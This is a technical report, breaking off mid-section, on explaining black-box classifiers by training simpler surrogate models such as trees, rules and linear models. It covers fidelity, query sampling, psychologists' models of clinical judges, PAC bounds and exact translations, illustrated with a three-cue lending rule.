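# Explaining a black-box classifier by distilling it into a simpler model

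## What it means to explain a classifier by copying it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a lender's classifier takes a loan application and returns "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers are black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses this term both for functions too complicated for any person to understand and for functions that a company keeps secret. One way to study a black box is to train a simpler model to reproduce its answers and then examine the simpler model instead. Researchers call this distillation, surrogate modelling or model extraction.

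In this report, "the original" means the classifier under study, and "the copy" means the simpler model. Papers also call the original a "teacher", "target" or "black box", and the copy a "student", "surrogate" or "mimic". The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines a surrogate as a model that is trained to approximate a teacher and is interpretable in itself.

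The copy has to reproduce the original's decision function, the rule that assigns a class to every possible input. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) treats a classifier as a mapping from every combination of feature values to a class label, where a feature is one recorded property of the input, such as age or income. The mapping does not include how the program computes its answer, so two programs that return the same class for every input have the same decision function, even if one makes a single comparison and the other a billion multiplications.

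### Building a copy

A lender's original classifier might approve applicants who have at least two of a steady job, a home and savings. An analyst who cannot see this rule can still submit applications and record the decisions.

The analyst first chooses query points, the inputs that the original classifier will label. These may be real cases from past records or synthetic ones. TREPAN, a tree-extraction program from the 1990s, generated query points of its own. With three yes/no cues, the analyst can query all eight combinations, but with thirty there are more than a billion, so the analyst has to sample.

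The original classifier then labels the query points. A hard label gives only the predicted class, while a soft label gives the classifier's score or probability for each class, if the analyst can obtain it. If the lender's program returned the share of cues present, its soft labels would distinguish an application with two cues from one with three, even though both get the hard label "approve".

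The analyst next chooses a copy family, the type of model the copy will be. Guidotti and colleagues name decision trees, rules and linear models as the types that the field accepts as readable. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about single features that ends in a class, and a linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Size matters as much as type, since a deep tree, or a linear model with many non-zero weights, can be difficult to interpret, as Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. The analyst therefore has to balance faithfulness to the original against simplicity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses this compromise as minimising the sum of two penalties. The first is for departing from the original on a stated set of inputs, and the second is for complexity, multiplied by a number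 that sets how much simplicity matters.

Fitting the copy requires no special software. In *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, an ordinary tree becomes a global copy of the classifier when it is trained on the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones. It makes sense to interpret the copy only after comparing its predictions with the original's on inputs not used for fitting, because a flexible model can match the original on its training inputs but on few others.

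The table gives the lender's decisions for all eight combinations, beside those of two very simple copies.

| First cue | Second cue | Third cue | Original | Copy reading only the first cue | Copy reading only the second cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve | refuse | approve |
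| yes | no | no | refuse | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |

The copy that uses only the first cue agrees with the original on six of the eight combinations, or 75%. It errs on the applicant who has only the first cue and on the applicant who has only the other two. The rule treats the cues alike, so a copy that uses only the second cue, or only the third, also reaches 75%. Software that must return one of these copies will pick it for some incidental reason, and the reader will conclude that the lender cares about jobs, homes, or savings, depending on which copy it returns.

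A tree that can test all three cues does better, agreeing with the original on all eight combinations. It tests the first two cues and, if they differ, follows the third. There are twelve such trees, since any cue can come first and the other two can come in either order on each branch. A linear copy that gives each cue one point and approves at two or more points is also perfect.

### Fidelity and accuracy

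The percentages above measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer. The disagreement rate is one minus fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's answer matches the true label, such as whether the applicant repaid or the patient fell ill. Guidotti and colleagues compute fidelity with the same formula as accuracy, using the original's answers in place of the true labels.

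Fidelity and accuracy can differ in either direction. Suppose that exactly those applicants with the first cue repay their loans, and that all eight combinations are equally common. The original then has an accuracy of 75%, as does the full tree, which has a fidelity of 100%. The copy that uses only the first cue has a fidelity of 75% but an accuracy of 100%. An analyst who wants to know how the lender decides needs the full tree, because it reproduces the lender's mistakes. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in tasks where models predict numbers. Linear copies tracked a neural network's output closely but predicted the truth worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

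A useless copy can also have a high overall fidelity. If the original refuses 95 of every 100 applicants, a copy that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95% but contains no information about approvals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes how some researchers compute fidelity separately for each class when the data are this lopsided. If the original supplies scores, analysts can compare those as well. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model built copies of clinical risk models from queries alone. On test inputs, the copies' scores differed from the originals' by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, a rescaling of probability, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's copies.

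A copy's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose that in the lender's records the second and third cues always coincide, so that everyone who owns a home has savings and nobody else does. Then only four of the eight combinations occur, and in all four the original's answer matches the second cue. A copy that reads only the second cue has a fidelity of 100% on the records but still 75% over all combinations. Testing on new records from the same source doesn't reveal the gap, because the two cues coincide there too.

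This copy is a short, correct summary for the applicants in the records. It fails when somebody applies with a home but neither a job nor savings, and it misleads anyone who asks whether a steady job can ever make a difference. Rudin describes a similar real-world problem. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history, and do not use race explicitly. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a copy could reproduce many of the predictions by using race, which the original never receives.

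### Copies that save cost, and copies of one neighbourhood

Engineers also use the word "distillation" for copying a classifier to save computation. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes distillation for explanation from the method that Hinton and colleagues published under that name in 2015, which transfers what an ensemble of neural networks has learned into one network. The single network takes less computation to run, but it is still a neural network, and nobody expects to read it. The two uses also have different standards of success. If the small network corrects some of the ensemble's mistakes, the engineer benefits, but an analyst who uses a copy to explain the ensemble has to count each correction as a disagreement between the copy and the original.

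Copies also differ in how much of the original they have to match. A global copy imitates the whole decision function, while a local copy imitates it only around a single input, to explain that one decision. Guidotti and colleagues accordingly distinguish explaining a model from explaining an outcome. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the steps that local methods share. These methods, of which LIME is perhaps the most popular, generate points near the input, have the original label them, optionally give nearer points more weight, and fit a readable model to the result. The copy's fit is also tested locally. For example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity only on data generated around the instance being explained.

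The lender's rule approves an applicant who has the first and second cues but not the third. If one cue changes at a time, it still approves when the third is added but refuses when either of the others is removed. The local copy for this applicant is therefore "approve when the first and second cues are both present", which omits the third cue. For an applicant who has all three, no single change alters the decision, so the local copy is just "approve". Each copy matches the original exactly for its own applicant and any single-cue change, but across all eight combinations of cues, the first copy agrees with the original on only six.

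The size of the neighbourhood can change even the direction of a feature's influence. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on a toy dataset with two features and fitted linear classifiers to points drawn from circles of various sizes around one input. The first feature's weight was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones, where the copies also matched the network better. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global copy can smooth away the different patterns the original follows in different regions, and recommends flagging the places where the copy is unreliable. An analyst who wants to know what a classifier does in general, or to compare it with another classifier, still needs a global copy, because a collection of local ones does not provide a single rule.

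### Psychologists' models of judges

Psychologists were fitting simple models to people's decisions long before anyone needed to explain a neural network. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wanted to describe how a clinician turns test scores and symptoms into a judgment. He proposed to represent the judgment as a weighted sum of these cues, using regression to choose the weights that make the sum correlate most highly with the clinician's ratings.

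Hoffman took his examples from four people who had been judges in studies at Oregon. Two of them rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and the weighted sums correlated .948 and .829 with their ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of the shortfall came from the judges' inconsistency. Each rated the same profiles again some days later, and Hoffman estimated the reliability of their ratings at .876 and .836. After he corrected for the inconsistency, the linear model explained virtually all of the variation in one judge's ratings and all but 17.7% in the other's.

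Hoffman then asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to importance. The judge whom the linear model fitted almost perfectly gave weights that clearly differed from the model's on three cues, while the judge it fitted less well gave weights close to the model's. Hoffman also discussed a counselling psychologist who said he judged by patterns, in which certain scores counted in pairs and mattered mainly at the extremes. A model built to that description correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings of sociability, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91.

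Hoffman refused to claim that the psychologist was adding up scores without knowing it, even if the model predicted every judgment perfectly. He offered two formulas for combining cues X and Y: their sum, and the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. The expression under the root is the square of the sum, so the two formulas always give the same number for positive scores. No one could tell from a record of judgments which formula a judge was using.

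He borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to describe this situation. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so chemical analysis can't distinguish them, but optical tests show that their crystal structures differ. When aragonite changes into calcite over time, mineralogists call the calcite a paramorph. By analogy, a paramorphic model of a judge reproduces the judgments, but how completely or accurately it represents the process that produced them remains unknown.

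Hoffman also saw that the weights in such a model are easy to misread. In one of his examples, the first cue correlates .40 with the judgment, the second does not correlate with it at all, and the two cues correlate .707 with each other. Regression gives the second cue a substantial negative weight, −.566, and would do so even if the judge had never seen that cue. Hoffman corrected for this by multiplying each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgment and dividing by the share of variation that the whole model explains, which here assigns 100% to the first cue and nothing to the second. The correction works in this example but not for the lender's records, where two cues coincide exactly and no statistic can divide the credit between them.

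In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked a different question, whether a model of a judge predicts the truth better than the judge does. He thought it might, because people get tired or distracted and judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. A formula fitted to a judge's decisions should therefore keep the judge's policy and remove the noise. It should also lose any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, and Goldberg wanted to know which effect was larger.

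The data came from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using the patients' profiles on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model with 11 MMPI scales to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions had a correlation of .31. The model did better than the person for 86% of the psychologists. Goldberg also tested the models on new cases. Models fitted to half of the profiles did better than the psychologists in 86% of the comparisons on the other half, and models fitted to a tenth did better in 72% of the comparisons on the remainder.

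An equation in the paper accounts for the size of the gain:

gain = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnosis and the best weighted sum of the cues, and Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's model, a measure of fidelity. G is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the judge's model, and C is the correlation between what each leaves unexplained. The first term is the benefit of consistency, and the second is the loss of valid nonlinear judgment. With Goldberg's averages (G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77, C = .08), the benefit is about .07 and the loss about .05, and the difference is close to the observed gain of .03. The equation also explains why modeling did not help when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average reached .35 and its model only .33, because averaging had already removed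 most of the noise, so the model had little left to gain and still lost the nonlinear part.

The advantage was small, and in one of the seven patient samples the typical psychologist beat the typical model by .067. The models' greater accuracy is also little evidence of how the psychologists worked. Goldberg called it "probably somewhat inappropriate" to use such models to explain how clinicians combine cues, though he saw little controversy about their power to predict judgments. A later paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, supports his caution. In an example from graduate admissions, an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated .48 with later faculty ratings, while the admissions committee's own judgment correlated .19. Those weights were not derived from the committee's judgments, so a model's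 success in outpredicting a judge is not evidence that it has captured how the judge decides. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of Meehl's data, found that models which account for the scatter of scores within a profile fit the clinicians' judgments better than the linear model does. Goldberg's linear models had therefore left out part of the psychologists' decision functions, even though they often predicted better than the psychologists did.

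### Function and process

The lender's program could count the cues and check whether there are at least two. It could also look up the answer in a list of eight rows, or check whether the first two cues match and use the third only if they don't. All three programs have the same decision function, so no number of queries could distinguish them by their answers. A copy learns only from those answers, so it can only support claims about the function.

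People often need to know which outputs a classifier gives for which inputs. From a copy that matches a lender's program everywhere, an applicant can learn that no single cue is enough for approval, and that someone with a job and a home does not need savings. The copy doesn't show whether the program checks the job first, though a tree with the job at its root may suggest that it does. Nor does it show whether the program counts the cues. An engineer who has to repair the program would need to know these things. If the copy is imperfect, even claims about the program's outputs hold only for inputs where the two agree, and an analyst who has tested the copy on one set of inputs needs a separate argument that they agree on others.

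Recent authors make much the same distinction as Hoffman. Ras and colleagues call a distilled model's explanation a hypothesis about why the network assigned a label. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), a critique of a method for explaining image-and-text models, cautions that a surrogate may perform almost as well as the original and still reach its predictions differently. Rudin would call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

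She also argues that an explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, since it would then equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. This is too strong as a statement about functions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to compile any random forest (a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees) into a single tree of minimal size with an identical decision function. That tree may still be too large to read. It also computes the answer differently, by following one path of questions instead of running every tree in the forest on each input.

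## Theory: how closely a simpler model can match a decision function

Vidal and Schiffer's method can find a tree that matches a random forest on every input because it uses the forest's internal structure. An analyst who can only send queries must rely on the classifier's outputs, and usually wants a smaller model than an exact match would require. How closely that model can match the classifier depends on which functions its family contains and which inputs the analyst has queried.

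### Copying as projection

Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, study the most restricted form of the problem, in which the analyst has no training data, knows nothing of the original's internals, and receives only hard labels. The analyst looks for the member g of the copy family whose decisions come closest to those of the original's decision function f. They call this projecting f onto the family. The projection is f itself if the family contains f, and otherwise the nearest substitute, as when f has a curved boundary and the family has only straight ones.

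For hard labels, the measure of closeness is the disagreement rate:

R(g) = probability that g(z) ≠ f(z), for an input z drawn from a distribution P

The analyst estimates R(g) by drawing N query points from P and calculating the share on which the two models disagree. P therefore determines what counts as a good match. Query points that resemble the training data produce a copy that matches the original where real cases are common. But Unceta and colleagues point out that when two classes are well separated, few real cases lie near the boundary, so such a copy may behave quite differently from the original there. To learn how the original treats unusual inputs, the analyst needs to include such inputs among the query points.

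Unceta and colleagues state the full problem as choosing the copy's parameters and the set of query points together to minimise disagreement with the original plus a penalty for complexity. Taken literally, this formula has a useless solution. If every query point comes from one class, a copy that always returns that class is very simple and never disagrees with the original. They leave the joint problem to later research and use a simplification they call the single-pass copy. The analyst generates one large set of query points, has the original label them, and fits the copy once.

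### Why copying differs from learning

A model that learns from data has a limited number of examples, and their labels are noisy. For example, two loan applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay, so no function of the record can predict both outcomes correctly. A flexible model may fit this noise, so practitioners hold back some data to check whether it has.

Unceta and colleagues argue that copying avoids both difficulties. The original always gives the same input the same class, so at least one function, the original itself, fits all the labels. The analyst can also generate new labelled points without limit. In theory, a copy with enough capacity can therefore match the original on every query point, and its disagreement elsewhere shrinks towards zero as the analyst adds more query points.

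With a finite number of query points, many copies fit equally well but differ between those points. Unceta and colleagues recommend the simplest copy whose disagreement on the query points stays within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable. They demonstrate this by copying a neural network with a support vector machine, a type of classifier in which one setting controls how sharply the boundary can bend. They start with a setting that fits every query point, then gradually lower it until the error changes by more than 0.0001. The simpler copy matches the network better on new points than the most flexible copy does. A learner with noisy labels could not choose the setting from the training points alone, because a perfect fit may mean that the model has fitted the noise.

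The argument assumes that the original answers consistently and that queries cost almost nothing. But a classifier with random elements returns noisy labels, and an online service may charge for each answer or limit the number of queries. The argument also assumes that the copy has enough capacity, but a copy small enough to read often doesn't. A three-question tree can't fit every label of a complicated original, and the details it can't express affect its fitting much as noise would.

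### Capacity error and sampling error

A copy can therefore fall short for two different reasons. Let R* be the lowest disagreement rate that any member of the copy family achieves over P. The disagreement rate of a particular copy g is then

R(g) = R* + [R(g) − R*]

R* is the capacity error. It is above zero when no model in the family matches the original, and more queries can't reduce it. The term in brackets is the sampling error, which arises because the query points miss regions where the copy and the original differ. This term also grows if the fitting program fails to find the best model in the family.

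The lender's rule from the previous section approves anyone with at least two of three cues. A copy limited to one cue disagrees with the rule on two of the eight combinations (25%) even after the analyst has queried all eight, so its error comes entirely from limited capacity. Now suppose the analyst allows full trees but queries only the four combinations in the lender's records, where the second and third cues coincide. A tree that tests only the second cue fits all four, but it also disagrees with the rule on two of the eight combinations. This is sampling error, because the family contains a perfect tree but the four queries can't distinguish it from the one-cue tree. Querying the four missing combinations would correct this error, but it would not improve copies limited to one cue.

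An analyst can often tell whether the copy lacks capacity or was fitted on too few queries by testing it on fresh points. High disagreement on both the fitting points and the fresh ones suggests a lack of capacity (or a poor fitting program), while high disagreement on only the fresh ones suggests too few queries. The fresh points have to cover the whole region of interest, or they may miss the same areas the fitting points missed.

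The capacity a copy needs also depends on how well the boundaries its model family can form suit the original's. Suppose two features each range evenly from 0 to 1, and the original approves whenever the first exceeds the second. A linear copy can match this rule exactly. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. If it divides the square into k equal vertical strips and makes one horizontal cut in each, it disagrees with the original on 1/(4k) of the square. A disagreement rate of 1% therefore takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves, and halving that rate doubles the number of leaves. The tree has the advantage when the original's boundary runs parallel to the axes, as a random forest's does. Unceta and colleagues note that a tree copies such an original more easily than a support vector machine with smooth boundaries does.

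The type of model chosen for the copy also affects which queries are worth making. If the copy's boundary can only be a straight line, using queries to trace every twist in the original's boundary is wasted effort.

### Classes that occupy little space

Sampling error is most severe for a class that fills a small part of the input space. Uniformly drawn points land in each class in proportion to its volume, however many training examples the class had. Unceta and colleagues call this problem volume imbalance. They illustrate it with a toy dataset that has equal numbers of examples from two classes, where uniform sampling of the resulting classifier returns very few points from one of them. If the classes fill shares p₊ and p₋ of the space, they give the standard error of the measured disagreement as proportional to

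1/√(N·p₊) + 1/√(N·p₋)

The smaller class dominates this sum. For example, an original model with 20 features might assign the positive class only when every feature lies in the upper half of its range. The positive class then fills (1/2)²⁰ of the space, or about one part in 1.05 million. A million query points drawn uniformly contain 0.95 positive examples on average and have a 39% chance of containing none. Collecting 1,000 positive examples would take about a billion queries.

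The formula does not describe the overall disagreement rate. The standard error of that rate is √(R(1 − R)/N), which doesn't depend on the class volumes and can't exceed 0.0005 for a million points. In the 20-feature example, a copy that always answers "negative" disagrees with the original about once in a million inputs, and the sample will correctly show a rate near zero. The class volumes matter if the analyst computes the error within each class and averages the two. That average is 50% for the always-negative copy, and a sample with one positive example, or none, can't estimate it with any precision. The paper's derivation switches from the first quantity to the second when it divides by the number of points in each class instead of by all N. The class-by-class error is still the better guide for an analyst who wants to know what puts an input into the rare class.

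As one remedy, Unceta and colleagues propose generating points until every class has the same number. This gives the copy enough examples to learn from, but in the 20-feature case, finding each positive example by uniform sampling still takes about a million queries. For data with many features, they suggest drawing points from a normal distribution, because uniform sampling places most points in regions where no real data lie. Images and text are harder still. A random grid of pixels, for example, hardly ever resembles a photograph, so the analyst generally needs real examples from which to generate plausible queries.

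*Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (Unceta, Palacios et al., 2019) develops two ways to choose more informative queries. The first, boundary sampling, draws points at random until two have different labels. It then repeatedly halves the line between them until it has two points very close together on opposite sides of the boundary. From there it takes small steps in a random direction, turning back whenever the label changes, leaving a trail of points on both sides. Half of the final set comes from such trails and half from uniform sampling.

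The other method, fast Bayesian sampling, maintains a statistical model of the original classifier that estimates uncertainty at every point. The program queries the original where uncertainty is high, giving extra weight to places where the statistical model predicts a change of class. Each update uses only a fixed number of earlier points (1,000 in the experiments), so running time grows in proportion to the number of points rather than to its cube.

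Unceta and colleagues compared both methods with uniform sampling and with a technique adapted from research on attacks against classifiers, using small neural networks trained on six datasets. Boundary sampling was better suited to linear problems, and fast Bayesian sampling gave the best copies when there were few points. With enough points, all four methods produced equally good copies. Boundary sampling doesn't solve the problem in the 20-feature example, because it can't start searching for the boundary until a random draw hits the rare class, which takes about a million draws on average.

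Statuto, Unceta and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable and Efficient Iterative Method for Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, return to choosing points and parameters jointly. Their scheme alternates between selecting the points on which the current copy disagrees most with the original and refitting the copy to those points while keeping it as simple as the tolerance allows. Choosing points to maximise the disagreement that the parameters minimise rules out the useless solution of the earlier formula. In the practical version, the program adds random points in each round and drops those the copy has already learned, as judged by a measure of the copy's uncertainty.

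Statuto and colleagues report that, on 58 datasets, this iterative method needed 85–93% less data and memory than the single pass and converged 80% faster on average, with no significant loss in performance. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, a copy fitted to a steadily growing set of points converges to the single-pass copy fitted to the complete set. The method therefore saves computation, but if no model in the copy family can reproduce the original, the iterative copy converges to the same imperfect match as the single-pass copy.

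### What fidelity implies about accuracy

An analyst without labelled data may want to infer a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. Unceta and colleagues propose multiplying the original's accuracy by the copy's fidelity:

estimated accuracy of the copy = accuracy of the original × (1 − R)

Suppose the original classifies 800 of 1,000 two-class cases correctly, and the copy disagrees with it on 100 of them. The formula gives 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, or 720 correct cases. But with only two classes, each disagreement turns either a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. If all 100 disagreements fall on cases the original got right, the copy is correct on 700. If they all fall on the original's mistakes, the copy is correct on 900. If they are spread evenly across all 1,000 cases, the copy loses 80 right answers and gains 20, so it is correct on 740, which is 20 more than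 the formula gives because the formula leaves out the gains.

The product is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. Fidelity implies only that the two accuracies differ by at most the disagreement rate. This limit also holds with three or more classes, where the two models can disagree and both be wrong. Unceta and colleagues treat the original's accuracy as a ceiling for the copy, but their results include exceptions. On a wine dataset, a logistic regression copy had an accuracy of 0.94, while the original had 0.92.

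The limit applies only if the analyst measures accuracy and disagreement on the same data. Unceta and colleagues measured disagreement on synthetic points and accuracy on real ones. In one application, a decision tree copied a mortgage-default predictor whose accuracy was 0.77. The tree disagreed with the predictor on 3.5% of the synthetic points but on 15% of the test data. If the rate had been 3.5% on the test data too, the tree's accuracy would have been at least 0.735, but it averaged 0.71. For the wine copy, the estimated accuracy was too low, at 0.70 against an actual 0.94, because many of the disagreements were in regions that contained no wines.

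Equal accuracy is also poor evidence that two models agree. In a loan-default example from the same paper, the original model and its copy both had an accuracy of about 0.63 but disagreed on 45% of the training data.

### Guarantees from learning theory

These calculations apply to a copy that already exists, but learning theory can provide guarantees before training, usually in the form of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Under a PAC guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of examples, the model misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution.

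*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) adapts this definition to copying. A PAC-distillation algorithm receives the original model, for example all the weights of a neural network, and a sample of inputs from an unknown distribution. For every original in a given class and every distribution, it must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a copy whose disagreement rate is at most ε. Distillation is never harder than learning, because the algorithm can always label the sample with the original and learn from the labels. It may be easier, because the algorithm has more information than a learner or an analyst who can only query the original.

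If the copy family can match every original to any desired accuracy, and the possible inputs can be listed one by one, even in an endless list, Boix-Adserà proves that a sample of ln(1/δ)/ε inputs is enough to keep the disagreement rate within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For a disagreement rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, that is 300 inputs, however complicated the original. The algorithm in the proof arranges the possible inputs in a series of ever larger finite sets, takes the smallest set that contains the whole sample, and returns a copy that agrees with the original throughout that set. If inputs outside the set had a total probability above 1%, the chance that 300 draws all missed them would be less than 5%.

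The theorem's condition excludes most human-readable copies. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the condition requires the family to contain an exact equivalent of every original, so the algorithm needs no sample. The theorem does not cover families that must grow to reach higher accuracy, like the staircase trees above. It also puts no limit on computing time.

For a small tree, a more realistic goal is an error within ε of the best in the family. Boix-Adserà shows that this can require a very large sample. In his example, the original always outputs 0, and the possible inputs come in m pairs. Every copy in the family wrongly outputs 1 for exactly one input in each pair, so the best copy errs on the less common one. The algorithm has full access to the original, but it has to learn from the sample which inputs are common. For ε up to 1%, coming within ε of the best copy takes at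 least m/(20,000·ε²) draws. With 20 yes/no features and ε at 1%, that is about 262,000 draws, a quarter of the number of possible inputs. An earlier result that Boix-Adserà cites shows that for some families no finite sample is enough.

Distillation's clearest advantage over learning is in computing time. By a standard conjecture, learning a function of 100 yes/no features that depends on only five of them takes on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, operations from noisy random examples. Once a neural network has learned the function, an analyst can recover it with far less work, using only queries to the network. The analyst starts with two inputs that get different answers, changes half of the features on which they differ, checks which half contains a change of answer, and repeats the process on that half. This finds one feature that matters in about seven queries. For d features of which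 k matter, the total number of queries grows as k·log d + 2ᵏ·log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. In this example, that is below 200 at 99% confidence, ignoring a constant factor.

Decision trees are more difficult to extract from a network. The problem is NP-hard even with unlimited queries, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by reading the network's internal activations. He assumes that, for each path from the root of the hidden tree, some weighted sum of the activations shows whether the input satisfies every condition on the path. His algorithm tests candidate paths for this property, extends the promising ones, and assembles a tree from them. Under that assumption, it runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem when inputs are evenly distributed.

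He tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees over 100 yes/no features. For five trees of depth five, the most thorough search recovered four perfectly and matched the other on 97% of inputs, after testing about 0.02% of the possible paths. A network trained on ordinary data may not contain a tree to recover, and then neither the theorem nor the experiment predicts how well a tree would match it.

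Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, seek a guarantee for trees that an analyst extracts through queries. Their program, TREPAC, calculates how many query points it needs, has the original label them, and adds questions to a tree until the tree misclassifies at most k of the points or reaches a size limit. The reasoning behind the number of points is simplest when k is zero. A tree that disagrees with the original on more than a share ε of inputs has a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ of agreeing on all m random points. If the family contains H trees, the probability that any such bad tree passes is at most H·(1 − ε)ᵐ. This is below δ when

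m ≥ ln(H/δ)/ε

Ozaki and colleagues extend the bound to trees with up to k errors on the query points:

m ≥ (1/ε)·[ln(H·(k + 1)·ε¹⁻ᵏ/δ) + k] + k

They calculate m for 22 yes/no features, with ε at 20% and δ at 10%. A tree with three questions needs 124 points if it makes no errors, or 277 if it may make ten. A tree with 18 questions needs 321 points with no errors and 546 with fifteen. They then apply TREPAC to language models, using a sentence template that has only 360 possible versions, so an analyst could have queried all of them and measured the fidelity exactly.

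There are also reasons to doubt these figures. The last step of the proof replaces m with the smaller quantity k/ε, which makes the requirement too weak. The paper also counts the trees with n questions about F features as n to the power F, but each question can concern any of the F features, so the count should grow as F to the power n. Multiplying the number of possible tree shapes by the number of ways to choose features and leaf labels gives about 4 × 10³⁸ trees with 18 questions. With that count, the simple bound for k = 0 requires 456 points instead of 321. For trees with three questions, the correction lowers the requirement from 124 points to 80.

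Even a correct bound applies only to the distribution that generated the query points. If the analyst draws sentences uniformly from a template, the bound doesn't guarantee fidelity on ordinary prose. Ozaki and colleagues also assume that the original model is equivalent to some tree in the family. Without that assumption, the program may never find a tree that meets the error limit.

Testing a finished copy on fresh queries often gives a guarantee with fewer queries. If the copy agrees with the original on all 300 fresh random points, the analyst can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%, regardless of the type of model used for the copy or how it was fitted. If they sometimes disagree, testing 10,000 fresh points lets the analyst conclude, with the same confidence, that the true disagreement rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. These guarantees,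 too, hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test points.

### Exact equivalents and their size

Some methods avoid sampling by translating the original model into a readable form that matches it everywhere. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) translates neural networks into lists of rules. It works on networks whose inputs are categories, such as colours or age bands, and whose neurons output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. Each neuron then follows a single linear formula within each of a finite number of regions, and a rule can describe each region. The program derives the rules for the first layer from the weights and combines them layer by layer until it reaches the output.

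In their example, a network classifies a tomato as ripe or not ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Its two hidden neurons each output 1 for a medium or big red tomato and 0 for any other. The final neuron adds the two outputs, subtracts 1, and outputs "ripe" if the result is not negative. The equivalent rule list classifies a tomato as ripe if it is red and big, ripe if it is red and medium, and not ripe otherwise.

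Larger networks can require far more work, because a neuron that receives input from p others, each with a list of n rules, may have nᵖ combinations of rules. Ten inputs with ten rules each give ten billion combinations. Lal and Mithal reduce the work by listing the features in the same order in every rule, which lets the program discard contradictory combinations quickly, but the final list can still be long. The translation is exact only for categorical inputs. Continuous inputs must first be sorted into bands, and the network's behaviour within each band is lost.

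Vidal and Schiffer's "born-again" trees are as small as an exact equivalent can be, but that can still be enormous. With three cues, the tree equivalent to the lender's rule has six leaves, because each path can stop as soon as two answers agree. Suppose instead that the lender considers 21 cues and approves applicants who have at least 11. A forest of 21 trees, each testing one cue, can implement this rule by majority vote with 42 leaves in total. In a single equivalent tree, a path can stop only after 11 answers of the same kind. This can happen in 705,432 ways, and each needs its own leaf. A tree that tests only one cue is easy to read but matches the lender's decision on just 59% of the possible applications, compared with 75% when there were three cues.

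A linear copy that gives each of the 21 cues one point and approves when the total reaches 11 is short and exact. The rule is therefore simple in one family of models and unmanageable in another, and an analyst who has only the original classifier's outputs does not know in advance which family will suit it.

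## Benchmark experiments: trees, rules and linear models as copies

An analyst can test which model family suits a classifier by building copies from several families and comparing their fidelity. Such benchmarks go back to the 1990s, when neural networks were more accurate than decision trees on many problems but nobody could interpret them.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, a program that builds a decision-tree copy of a neural network using only the classes that the network returns. Most earlier programs looked inside the network and wrote rules for its individual neurons. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), objects that many of these programs worked only on networks with a special design or training method, and that their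 rule lists got longer as networks got larger.

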